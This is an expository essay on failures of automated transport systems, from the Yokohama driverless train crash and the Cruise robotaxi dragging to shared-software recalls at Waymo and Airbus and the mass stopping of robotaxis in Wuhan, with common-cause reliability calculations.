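Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line had run without drivers since 1994. On 1 June 2019, a five-car train due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus at 20:15 instead ran backwards into the buffer at the end of the track. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) records that 17 of the 25 passengers were injured, 12 of them seriously.

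Two wires set the direction of the train's motors, one for outbound journeys and one for inbound. If neither wire was live, the motor controllers used the last direction stored in their memory. The outbound wire lay against the sharp edge of a steel plate, probably since the manufacturer built the train in 2013, and vibration wore through its insulation. During the 19:15 outbound journey, the wire short-circuited and broke. Nothing seemed wrong, because the direction in memory was still outbound.

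| Journey | Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Direction of the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:15 outbound, before the break | Live | Dead | Outbound |
| 19:15 outbound, after the break | Dead | Dead | Outbound, from memory |
| 19:43 inbound | Dead | Live | Inbound |
| 20:15 outbound | Dead | Dead | Inbound, from memory |

Before the last departure, a computer at the station checked the train's direction and let the train leave because it sent the signal "outbound". That signal came from a different, working pair of wires that determined which end of the train counted as the front. The station computer's process model therefore showed an outbound train while the motors were set to run inbound.

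Two other protections could have stopped the train. One detected backward movement by comparing the train's motion with the direction on the two wires, but with both wires dead it had no direction to compare. The other applied the brakes if a train overran the platform towards the buffer. It relied on an antenna at the far end of the train, which did not reach the protected stretch until the train had pushed about nine centimetres into the buffer. The buffer could handle a train at 10 km/h, and this one hit it at 25 km/h. The emergency brake came on only because the impact jolted a door open.

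A driver would have seen the platform sliding past in the wrong direction. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the crew of a staffed train would be expected to notice and make an emergency stop. They would probably have had enough time. The train had 24.5 metres to run, and if it gained speed steadily, it took about five seconds to cover the first half. Brakes as powerful as the motors could then have stopped it within the second half. The two staff watching the trains from the control room also had an emergency stop, but the first sign of trouble on their screens was the train's emergency brake coming on.

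The Japan Times (2019) reported that trains ran again three days later, with drivers in control.

Six other Japanese operators of driverless lines had already solved this problem by comparing several sources of information about direction and preventing trains from moving if the sources disagreed. On ordinary trains, the command to apply power normally cannot reach the motors unless a direction wire is live, so a broken wire keeps the train from moving. The Seaside Line's older trains sent power and direction commands separately, but their motor controllers had no memory for direction, so a broken direction wire would have kept them from moving too. The new trains became dangerous because they combined two designs that each had a good record: the older trains' wiring and a motor controller made for ordinary railways.

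An earlier version of the design, in which the train would have reported the state of the two direction wires themselves, might have caught the fault. The railway company and the train builder changed this during a design review because a train that backed up slightly to line up with the platform doors would have triggered a false disagreement.

The company and the builder held 32 design reviews, and there were 31 further meetings that included the component makers. They considered broken wires in some other circuits but not in this one. The builder thought the controller used its memory only for braking. The controller's maker also used the memory for driving, and assumed that another part of the train would check the direction before sending a command to apply power. The written specification covered the case where both wires were live, which should prevent the train from moving, but not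 a command to apply power when both were dead.

The builder also thought each component maker was responsible for the safety of its own part, while the railway company thought the builder was responsible for the whole train. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the parts did what their designers intended, but the designers had not told one another everything they needed to know.

Arguably, such gaps are inevitable, and a driver compensates for them without knowing anything about direction wires or controller memory. The board similarly says that a driverless system has to detect every abnormal state by itself. It also suggests that designing trains from past experience may be reaching its limits as trains become more complicated.

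But designers needed only to foresee that a train might move the wrong way, for any reason, and to check its actual direction against the intended one. They did not need to foresee this particular broken wire, so the Yokohama accident was mainly an engineering failure. The check would copy what a driver does, and it would work even if nobody had foreseen the cause. Such a check is harder to devise for hazards that are harder to name than a train going backwards.

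### Misreading a collision: the Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started crossing the far side of the intersection against her signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the robotaxi's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the robotaxi's actions from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one of them by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

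The robotaxi's sensors had tracked the woman from the start. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi reached her, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for collisions between other road users. She entered the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. If the robotaxi had braked at that instant, it would not have hit her. The software sent the braking command about half a second later, and the robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h.

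The left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It could have stayed there, but the software had classified the collision as a side impact. According to Cruise, this led the car to pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

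The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. One of its cameras captured her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. The car stopped only after her body had made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her as far as 30 metres.

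Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive human driver would have been aware of an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Accident reports seldom judge so directly what a human would have done, and this judgment came from a consultant hired by the car's own company. The dragging is therefore one of the clearest known examples of a failure that a human would have avoided.

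The first impact is harder to judge. Cruise called it unavoidable, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* cites Exponent's view that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman disagrees, arguing that a pedestrian stranded in the next lane was a warning and that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. A driver who reacted only when she entered the lane would have had 0.78 seconds, which is probably too little, but one who had slowed down on seeing her stuck in traffic could have stopped. The robotaxi had instead sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived.

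The kind of human matters as well. The Nissan's driver did not brake until after hitting her, and then fled.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) supports the view that more cautious engineering would have been enough to prevent the dragging. Cruise could have programmed its cars to wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or it could have kept safety drivers in the cars while the technology was still developing. The company changed the software and filed a recall the month after the accident.

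Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but the design could still be at fault. The machine set off a twentieth of a second after running somebody over, which left no time for anyone to check.

Still, the accident shows a problem that better collision sensors would not fix. A standard response is safe only if the software recognises what kind of event has happened. A person can realise, without having to categorise the event, that somebody who was in front of the car a moment ago and has disappeared must be close by, and may be under it. Engineers can add a rule for that case, but other collisions will fit none of their rules.

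The better remedy is for the car to wait for a human to confirm that it can move again, because this works even if the car has put the collision in the wrong category. It makes the system a little less automatic. It also leaves cars stopped in the road after minor bumps, which can be dangerous.

### Failing the easy cases: eight simulated autopilots

Engineers could trace the Yokohama accident to one wire and one missing line in a specification. An accident caused by software that learned to drive from examples may not be traceable to a missing line in this way. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports simulated tests of eight openly available autopilots. Four were modular, with separate components for tasks such as detecting objects and planning a path. The other four were end-to-end, with a trained model that goes more or less directly from sensor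 data to driving.

In every test, the autopilot merged onto a main road, changed lanes, or crossed an intersection with yield signs or traffic lights, and other traffic had priority. One car approached at the speed limit, and another was stopped on the autopilot's route just beyond the point where the paths met. The researchers varied the distances of both cars.

They could calculate when it was safe to go first. If the autopilot's car needs a time *T* to reach the meeting point and arrives there at speed *V*, two conditions must hold:

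- the approaching car is at least *T* × the speed limit away
- the stationary car is at least the braking distance from *V* beyond the meeting point

In one test of the autopilot built into the Carla driving simulator, the car started 11 metres from an intersection at 18 km/h. To go first safely, it needed the approaching car to be at least 27.6 metres away and the stationary car to be at least 12.6 metres beyond the meeting point. With less room, the autopilot should wait. Going first is possible but difficult at exactly these distances, and it gets easier with more room because every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe.

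Anyone who can pull out safely in front of a car 30 metres away should also manage it when the car is 40 metres away. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test implies that it passes the easier ones. The table separates failures near the limit from failures in cases easier than one the autopilot had already passed. Each percentage is a share of the test cases in one type of situation.

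| Autopilot | Design | Highest failure rate near the limit | Failure rate in easier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 55.4% | 3.9% (lane change) |
| Autoware | Modular | 61.2% | None found |
| Carla | Modular | 47.5% | None found |
| LGSVL | Modular | 58.1% | None found |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 65.5% | 1.7% (merging), 3.8% (lane change) |
| MILE | End-to-end | 60.3% | 7.3% (traffic lights) |
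| Transfuser | End-to-end | 71.5% | 4.2% (merging) |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 2.5% | 4.9% (merging) |

At intersections, LMDrive failed regardless of where the other cars were, for instance by taking the wrong route. The researchers therefore counted those failures separately, so its 2.5% is not a sign of skill.

Failures near the limit were far more common, but they are easier to understand because going first there requires precise judgment of speed and distance. Failures in the easier cases affected all four end-to-end autopilots and one of the four modular ones, Apollo. This suggests that end-to-end systems are more prone to them, but eight autopilots are a small sample. If the five with such failures had been picked at random from the eight, they would have included all four end-to-end systems about 7% of the time. Apollo's rate of 3.9% also falls within the end-to-end range of 1.7%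 to 7.3%, so the two types differ more in how many systems had these failures than in how often the affected systems failed.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) ran each test five times because the simulator could produce different sensor data for the same situation. In one merging test, with an approaching car 25 metres away and a stationary car 280 metres ahead, the autopilot InterFuser crashed in one of the five runs. It had passed all five runs of a harder case, with the stationary car only 40 metres ahead. A tester who ran the 280-metre case once would have had about an 80% chance of missing the failure. In another test, five runs had four different outcomes, including safe driving and crashes.

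The details also weaken the case against InterFuser. In that crash and several like it, InterFuser's car had already merged and stopped when the car behind failed to stop in time, so a human judge might put much of the blame on the car behind.

The Carla autopilot passed the difficult test by accelerating through the intersection. The researchers then started a new test from a point partway through that successful run, with the same speed and positions. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently and hit the approaching car. All eight autopilots, both modular and end-to-end, were inconsistent in this way when accelerating, and seven were when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second if it began braking at that speed than if it had begun braking at 30 and slowed to 27.5.

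The tests don't show directly whether a person would have done better, because no human drivers took them. People misjudge gaps in traffic too, but they rarely misjudge a large gap after judging a smaller one correctly, unless they are distracted or impaired. The researchers also designed every test to have a safe response, which was often just to wait.

The eight autopilots are openly available software, and commercial systems may be much better. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests of the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The team included three employees of the trucking company Torc Robotics. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the researchers added random errors to the data the truck's software received about that vehicle's position.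 The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. For comparison, the researchers also tested a simple mathematical model of a driver, which crashed in 40.1% of its runs.

The team then used machine learning to search for errors that would cause a crash. One method looked for errors that were both dangerous and fairly likely, and found nine collisions in 300 runs. The truck's brakes could have prevented five of the nine. Another method learned to produce crashes in 94.6% of runs. Neither figure estimates how often the truck would crash on a real road, because the search was designed to find crashes and the errors were the worst that the sensors should be allowed to make. But the crashes showed that the planner could fail despite 2,000 clean runs. Like MCAS, it could act dangerously because its information about the world was wrong.

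The commercial truck's record in random tests supports the view that the eight autopilots fail largely because their engineering is immature. Li and colleagues also think designers could remove some of the inconsistency. For example, an autopilot that always braked at a constant rate would stop the same way whether a test began at 30 metres per second or partway through the slowdown.

They are more pessimistic about end-to-end systems, and find it hard to imagine how anyone could design one that is guaranteed to be rational. A designer can write a rule that a larger gap is never worse than a smaller one, but training a system on examples does not ensure that it will follow that rule. Assessors who judge such a system by watching how it drives, as Britain proposes, would therefore have to test easy situations as well as unusual ones, and probably more than once.

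## One fault shared by every vehicle

If a company installed the autopilot InterFuser in 10,000 cars, all 10,000 would have the same trouble merging. Engineers first learned to calculate the effect of such common-cause failures in nuclear power stations, which rely on duplicate pumps, valves and sensors. *Common Cause Failures*, a set of university slides by Rausand, counts failures as common-cause only if they happen within a specified time. The time limit makes sense in a power station, where staff would have time to repair a pump that failed in March before its twin failed in June. In a fleet, repairing the first damaged car doesn't help the others while they all run the same software. The definition used by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, has no time limit, so it suits vehicles better.

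### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include shared faults in a reliability calculation is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming published in 1975. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains that the analyst divides each component's failures into a share *β* that has a common cause and a remaining share, 1 − *β*, that is random. According to PTC's reliability software help page *Beta Factor Model*, the model's main assumption is that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

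Suppose a train has two channels that can each apply the emergency brake, and each fails with probability *Q* = 0.0001 when the train needs it. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together with probability *Q*², or once in 100 million demands. With a shared part, the probability becomes

P(both fail) = *βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)²

If *β* is 5%, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is about 0.000000009. Both channels now fail together about once in 200,000 demands, 500 times as often as before. Nearly all of these failures have a shared cause, so a third channel hardly helps.

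| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if *β* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 200,000 |

Even if *β* is so small that only one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause, the two channels fail together twice as often as independence predicts. Making each channel more reliable does not remove the problem, because shared failures fall in proportion to *Q*, while coincidental ones fall in proportion to *Q*².

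For hardware, analysts often use values of *β* between 1% and 10%, based partly on maintenance records. Values are harder to set for software in digital control systems, because there is little operating experience to draw on. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the model to such software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, focusing on what makes copies of a program fail together. Two copies that receive the same input will normally give the same answer, right or wrong, so for a fault in the program *β* can be close to 100%. If the copies receive different inputs, one may fail while the other works. Two robotaxis with the same fault, driving on different streets, may meet the conditions that trigger it on different days or even in different years.

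### Why an average hides a shared fault

Suppose a company runs 10,000 vehicles, and each has a one in a million chance of crashing on any given day. The expected number of crashes is 0.01 a day however the vehicles' faults are related, but that relationship can completely change the pattern of crashes.

| | Independent faults | 5% of the risk shared | Wholly shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes per day | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
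| Crashes of single vehicles | One every 100 days | One every 105 days | None |
| Days on which all 10,000 crash | Practically never | 1 in 20 million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of ten years without a crash | Practically zero | Practically zero | 99.6% |

A wholly shared fault would cause all 10,000 crashes on one day, whereas independent faults would take about 2,700 years to cause that many, and hospitals could treat the injured as they came. Yet the company with the shared fault would almost certainly have the better record, because it would probably go ten years without a crash.

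A clean record is also much weaker evidence when vehicles share their faults. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after *n* trials without an accident, the true accident rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Ten years of the fleet's operation is 36.5 million vehicle-days. If the faults are independent, a clean record suggests fewer than one crash in about 12 million vehicle-days. If the faults are wholly shared, the fleet has had only 3,650 trials, one a day, and the same record can't rule out a disaster about every 1,200 days.

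A fault shared by every vehicle usually causes the same failure repeatedly, at different times. Few such faults would crash every vehicle on one day, because that would take a trigger that reaches the whole fleet at once, such as a date the software cannot handle.

### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, wrote a factual report on the first drone, which the independent website NTSB Reports reproduces. Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area's rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That day they made the first scan at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstacles. The mobile crane had arrived at 5:30 a.m. at a work site 1.25 miles from the drone base, but workers did not raise it until between 7:30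 and 8:00.

The first drone left at 9:47 and flew at its planned height of about 200 feet. Its data stopped at 9:49:03, when it was about 150 feet west of the crane. The crane's operator felt the impact, stopped work and was still assessing the strike when another drone arrived. The second drone had left the base at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first strike, according to its record on NTSB Reports. It followed the same route, and at 9:58 it fell from 200 feet to about 60 feet in four seconds before losing contact on the far side of the crane. A drone battery caught fire on the ground, but the NTSB recorded no injuries.

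The NTSB's factual reports do not give a probable cause. According to *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, a Particle.news digest, Amazon's review found no fault in its systems, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. Deliveries in Arizona stopped the day after the crashes and were due to restart the following day, Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*.

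Amazon may be right that each drone worked as designed, but the same failure still happened twice. The shared fault was that the operation treated the route as clear based on a scan almost three hours old. Scans were about five hours apart, and a crane can go up in half an hour. Neither drone went around the crane, and either would have hit it if it had flown alone that morning.

A helicopter pilot would probably have seen the crane, since the morning was calm and clear, with ten miles of visibility. Pilots do sometimes hit cranes. In January 2013, a helicopter pilot flying in poor visibility struck one on a tower in Vauxhall, London, killing himself and a person on the street. But if the first of two helicopter crews had hit the Tolleson crane, the second would still have been on the ground. A dispatcher who lost contact with the first helicopter would normally hold the next departure until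 somebody knew what had happened. Even if the dispatcher let the second helicopter leave, its crew could still have seen the crane.

The delay of more than seven minutes makes the second strike easier to judge than the first. The first drone's disappearance was reason enough to keep the second on the ground, even if nobody had recognised a crane. Amazon could have kept it there without a pilot on board, so the second strike is better evidence against how the company ran its operation than against flying without pilots.

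### Two robotaxis and one pickup

Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes a tow truck pulling the pickup, which faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going after the first collision, and the second Waymo hit the pickup a few minutes later. Neither Waymo had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

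Waymo said its software wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck stayed pointed in different directions. A person who sees a pickup attached to a tow truck knows that it will go where the tow truck goes, whichever way it faces. Gilboy (2024), in *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes*, suggests that the blame for the crashes could arguably be split because the pickup was improperly towed. But drivers have to cope with things like improperly towed trucks.

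After the first strike, human drivers would have had less of an advantage here than at Tolleson. If two taxi drivers had met the tow truck minutes apart, the first might not have warned the second in time, but the second would still have judged the scene independently. If each driver had a one in 1,000 chance of misjudging it, both would hit the pickup in about one in a million such pairs of encounters. The Waymos shared software, so after the first collision, a second was likely as soon as another Waymo met the truck from a similar position.

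A computer network could have passed on a warning faster than any taxi driver could, but Waymo's account mentions no warning from the first car to the second. The company began installing corrected software nine days after the crashes and finished on 12 January 2024. Until then, some or all of the fleet still had the fault, and the main protection was probably that the conditions that triggered it were rare.

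### The freeway recall

Another shared fault appeared in 2026, in a more common situation. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the American regulator NHTSA, states that one Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and that five more did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put in place measures to improve how its cars dealt with closures.

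On 18 May, despite those measures, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It estimated that all of them had the defect. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had received new software.

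All 3,871 cars were vulnerable, but the filing reports only 13 entries in these three episodes. The beta-factor model, which assumes that every component fails together, would have greatly overestimated the number of incidents on any one day, while a model of independent failures would have underestimated it. Human drivers making separate mistakes would seldom produce seven such entries in one region in a day, and most sober drivers would have understood what a row of cones meant.

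The update does not seem to have fully solved the problem. California's regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November because they kept entering construction zones. The failures could come from the original fault, a new one, or work zones that look different from those engineers used to test the update.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for these buses, but some then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

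Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and should move. As at Yokohama, the danger came from combining two designs that had each been acceptable alone.

The first known case was on 22 September, and police or school authorities issued 12 related citations over the next two months. There were no collisions, but one car in Austin, Texas, stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

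NHTSA had opened its first investigation that October on the basis of one incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents to be "high". Because the cars share software, an investigator can learn about all of them from one, whereas it would make little sense to draw such a conclusion about a million human drivers from one person's mistake.

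On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the correction had worked. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The Austin school district alone had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

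The query does not establish that the software fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has had no citations since March, and notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Without that total, or the number of buses the cars passed in each period, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate of violations rose or fell.

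At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a person. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software had stopped correctly, but the car had no way to reject the wrong answer, even though its query showed that it had detected a possible reason to wait.

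### Backups that fail with the system they back up

Designers sometimes run the same software on several computers in one system so that a second computer can take over if the first fails. This protects against a broken circuit in one computer, but it may do nothing about a fault in the software they share.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one in reserve, both running the same software. The software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. Engineers had written the code for the slower-moving Ariane 4, on which the number had always fitted. On Ariane 5 the number was too large, and both units shut down.

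The reserve unit failed first, less than a tenth of a second before the active one. The faulty calculation was not needed after lift-off. When the active unit failed, the main computer treated its error message as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, broke up under the strain and destroyed itself.

The inquiry board found that the designers had planned for random hardware faults. Shutting down a unit makes sense after a random fault, because the other unit is probably still working. But both units on Ariane 5 were measuring the same flight with the same program, so whatever overloaded one was bound to overload the other, which made *β* effectively 100% for this fault.

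Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, had a similar failure on 28 August 2023. Its computers received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, two navigation points with the same code, DVL. While looking for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, the software confused the two and chose Devils Lake, which the aircraft would have passed long before reaching Britain. It could not process the route and shut down to avoid sending controllers wrong information. The backup computer took over, received the same flight plan and shut down too, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

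A person handling the plans would have known that an aircraft could not leave British airspace over North Dakota, or would at least have set the confusing plan aside and taken the next one. So a person would have avoided the automatic system's failure, although people could not process plans nearly as fast. Controllers could still direct aircraft safely, but they had to limit traffic, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

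NATS said the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this one. That was good evidence that ordinary plans would not stop it, but no evidence that the backup could survive a plan that had stopped the main computer, because the two ran the same software. An independently written backup might have survived, though separate teams can make the same mistake.

### The Airbus A320 recall

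A shared fault does less harm if somebody recognises it after the first incident. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that tilt the aircraft up, down and sideways. Aircraft with a recent version of the computer's software were vulnerable.

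On 28 November, Airbus asked airlines to correct about 6,000 aircraft, and Europe's aviation regulator ordered them to do so before the aircraft flew again. Most aircraft needed only a return to the previous software, which took a few hours, but others needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

Radiation usually corrupts data in one computer at a time, so two vulnerable aircraft would probably not have failed at the same moment. But a strong solar storm could have raised the risk for every vulnerable aircraft in the air. The recall removed the risk that the failure would recur, and perhaps the risk that it would affect several aircraft at nearly the same time during such a storm.

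Airbus acted within a month of an incident in which nobody died. The Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, stayed in service with the same MCAS software after the Lion Air crash of October 2018, although pilots received new instructions. That December, the American aviation regulator estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. That average of one every few years may have made the danger seem less urgent than it was. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed 132 days after the first.

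### People share faults too

Human errors are also correlated. In October 2023, fog mixed with smoke on a Louisiana motorway led to pile-ups involving more than 150 vehicles, most of which presumably had competent drivers. Two pilots on the same overnight flight are likely to be tired at the same time, so the second pilot is a less reliable backup than if their errors were independent.

Training can teach thousands of people the same mistake. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 flew into another aircraft's wake, and the first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth so hard that the tail fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The NTSB found that the airline's training programme and the sensitivity of the rudder controls had contributed. Every pilot who had taken that course might have learned the same dangerous response.

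The school bus in Austin is another example. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, but four cars had passed the bus before it received the wrong answer and moved off, and a fifth followed it. These drivers didn't share a program, but they may have copied one another or all been impatient on a weekday morning.

So the *β* for human drivers is well above zero but should usually be lower than for identical software. In fog, some drivers slow down and others leave the road. Pilots with the same training have different earlier experience, and some will ignore a bad lesson. Thousands of cars running the same program have no such differences that can keep some of them from making the same error.

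Defenders of automation can answer that a company can also correct all those cars at once. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026. That same day, the company restricted how its cars operated in bad weather and changed their maps. NHTSA confirms that all 3,791 affected vehicles had the interim update by the end of the day. Lessons often spread much more slowly among human operators. The Lion Air crew that crashed did not know what the previous crew had learned about the same fault.

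The advantage can be large. Suppose a fleet meets a certain confusing situation once every five days and its cars always crash in it. If the company corrects the software 30 days after the first crash, the fleet will have about seven of these crashes and then no more. Human drivers who crash in one in ten of these situations would have about seven crashes every year. The automated fleet would therefore have fewer crashes in total by the end of the second year, even though it started with ten times the risk per encounter.

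This calculation assumes that the correction works and does not introduce another fault of the same kind. If a new fault as bad as the first appeared every year, the fleet would never gain its advantage. The Waymo and Airbus cases show that this is a practical concern.

| Shared fault | First known incident | Correction on every vehicle | Days | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 | No similar crash in Waymo's account |
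| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 | Further violations; NHTSA query open |
| Waymo, freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 | California freeway ban in November |

Software updates introduced both the school-bus fault and the A320's vulnerability to radiation. A system that can correct thousands of vehicles overnight can introduce a new fault in all of them just as quickly. A company can reduce that danger by updating a few vehicles first and watching them, as Waymo did when it spread the school-bus correction over 12 days. But the remaining cars keep the old fault while they wait, so the company has to judge whether the known fault is more dangerous than one the correction might introduce.

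## When every vehicle stops at once

The cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, a data network, a support centre and a rule for handling uncertain situations. The usual rule is to make a safe stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes this as slowing down, pulling over, stopping and turning on the hazard lights.

For a single car, stopping is usually a good rule. A car that misreads the road can hit something if it keeps moving. Once it stops, it can still be hit, but other drivers have a chance to see it and go round. Stopping also gives support staff time to look at the camera pictures, or a technician time to arrive. If a sensor fails on a quiet street, stopping is about the best the car can do.

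The car also has to choose where to stop. Stopping in its lane takes little more than working brakes, but leaves an obstacle in traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to steer to the kerb with whatever still works. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because it pulled over instead of staying where it was. Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes draft rules under which a car should move somewhere it does not hinder traffic and stop there if the driver ignores a request to take over.

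Tandon and colleagues point out that the safe stop relies on the surrounding traffic to adapt to a stationary car. Traffic can nearly always adapt to one stopped car, but adapting to a hundred is much harder. Suppose a company has ten recovery crews in a city, and each crew needs half an hour to reach a stopped car and drive it away. A single stopped car blocks its lane for half an hour. If 100 cars stop together, the crews need five hours to clear them all, and the cars block their lanes for a combined 275 hours, 550 times as long as the single car.

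Emergency vehicles are also more likely to meet a stopped car when many cars stop at once. If a city has 1,000 km of streets and a fire engine has to travel 5 km, one car that stops at a random spot has a 0.5% chance of being on the route. With 100 cars stopped at random spots, the chance of meeting at least one is 39%. The fire engine could often get past, but not in a narrow street or on a ramp.

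### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, has its largest fleet there, with more than 1,000 cars. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that some cars stood in fast lanes or in the centre of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Reuters cited a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 stopped cars.

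Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Another passenger waited ten minutes for promised help, then pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out.

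Lu's account suggests that his car could still drive well enough to get out of the way. If so, it stopped in a live lane because of how Baidu had designed its response to trouble.

Police said early the next morning that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure. Wang mentions online videos of stopped cars being hit from behind. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article written 100 days later, refers to several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid the robotaxis in time. Neither source gives the number of collisions.

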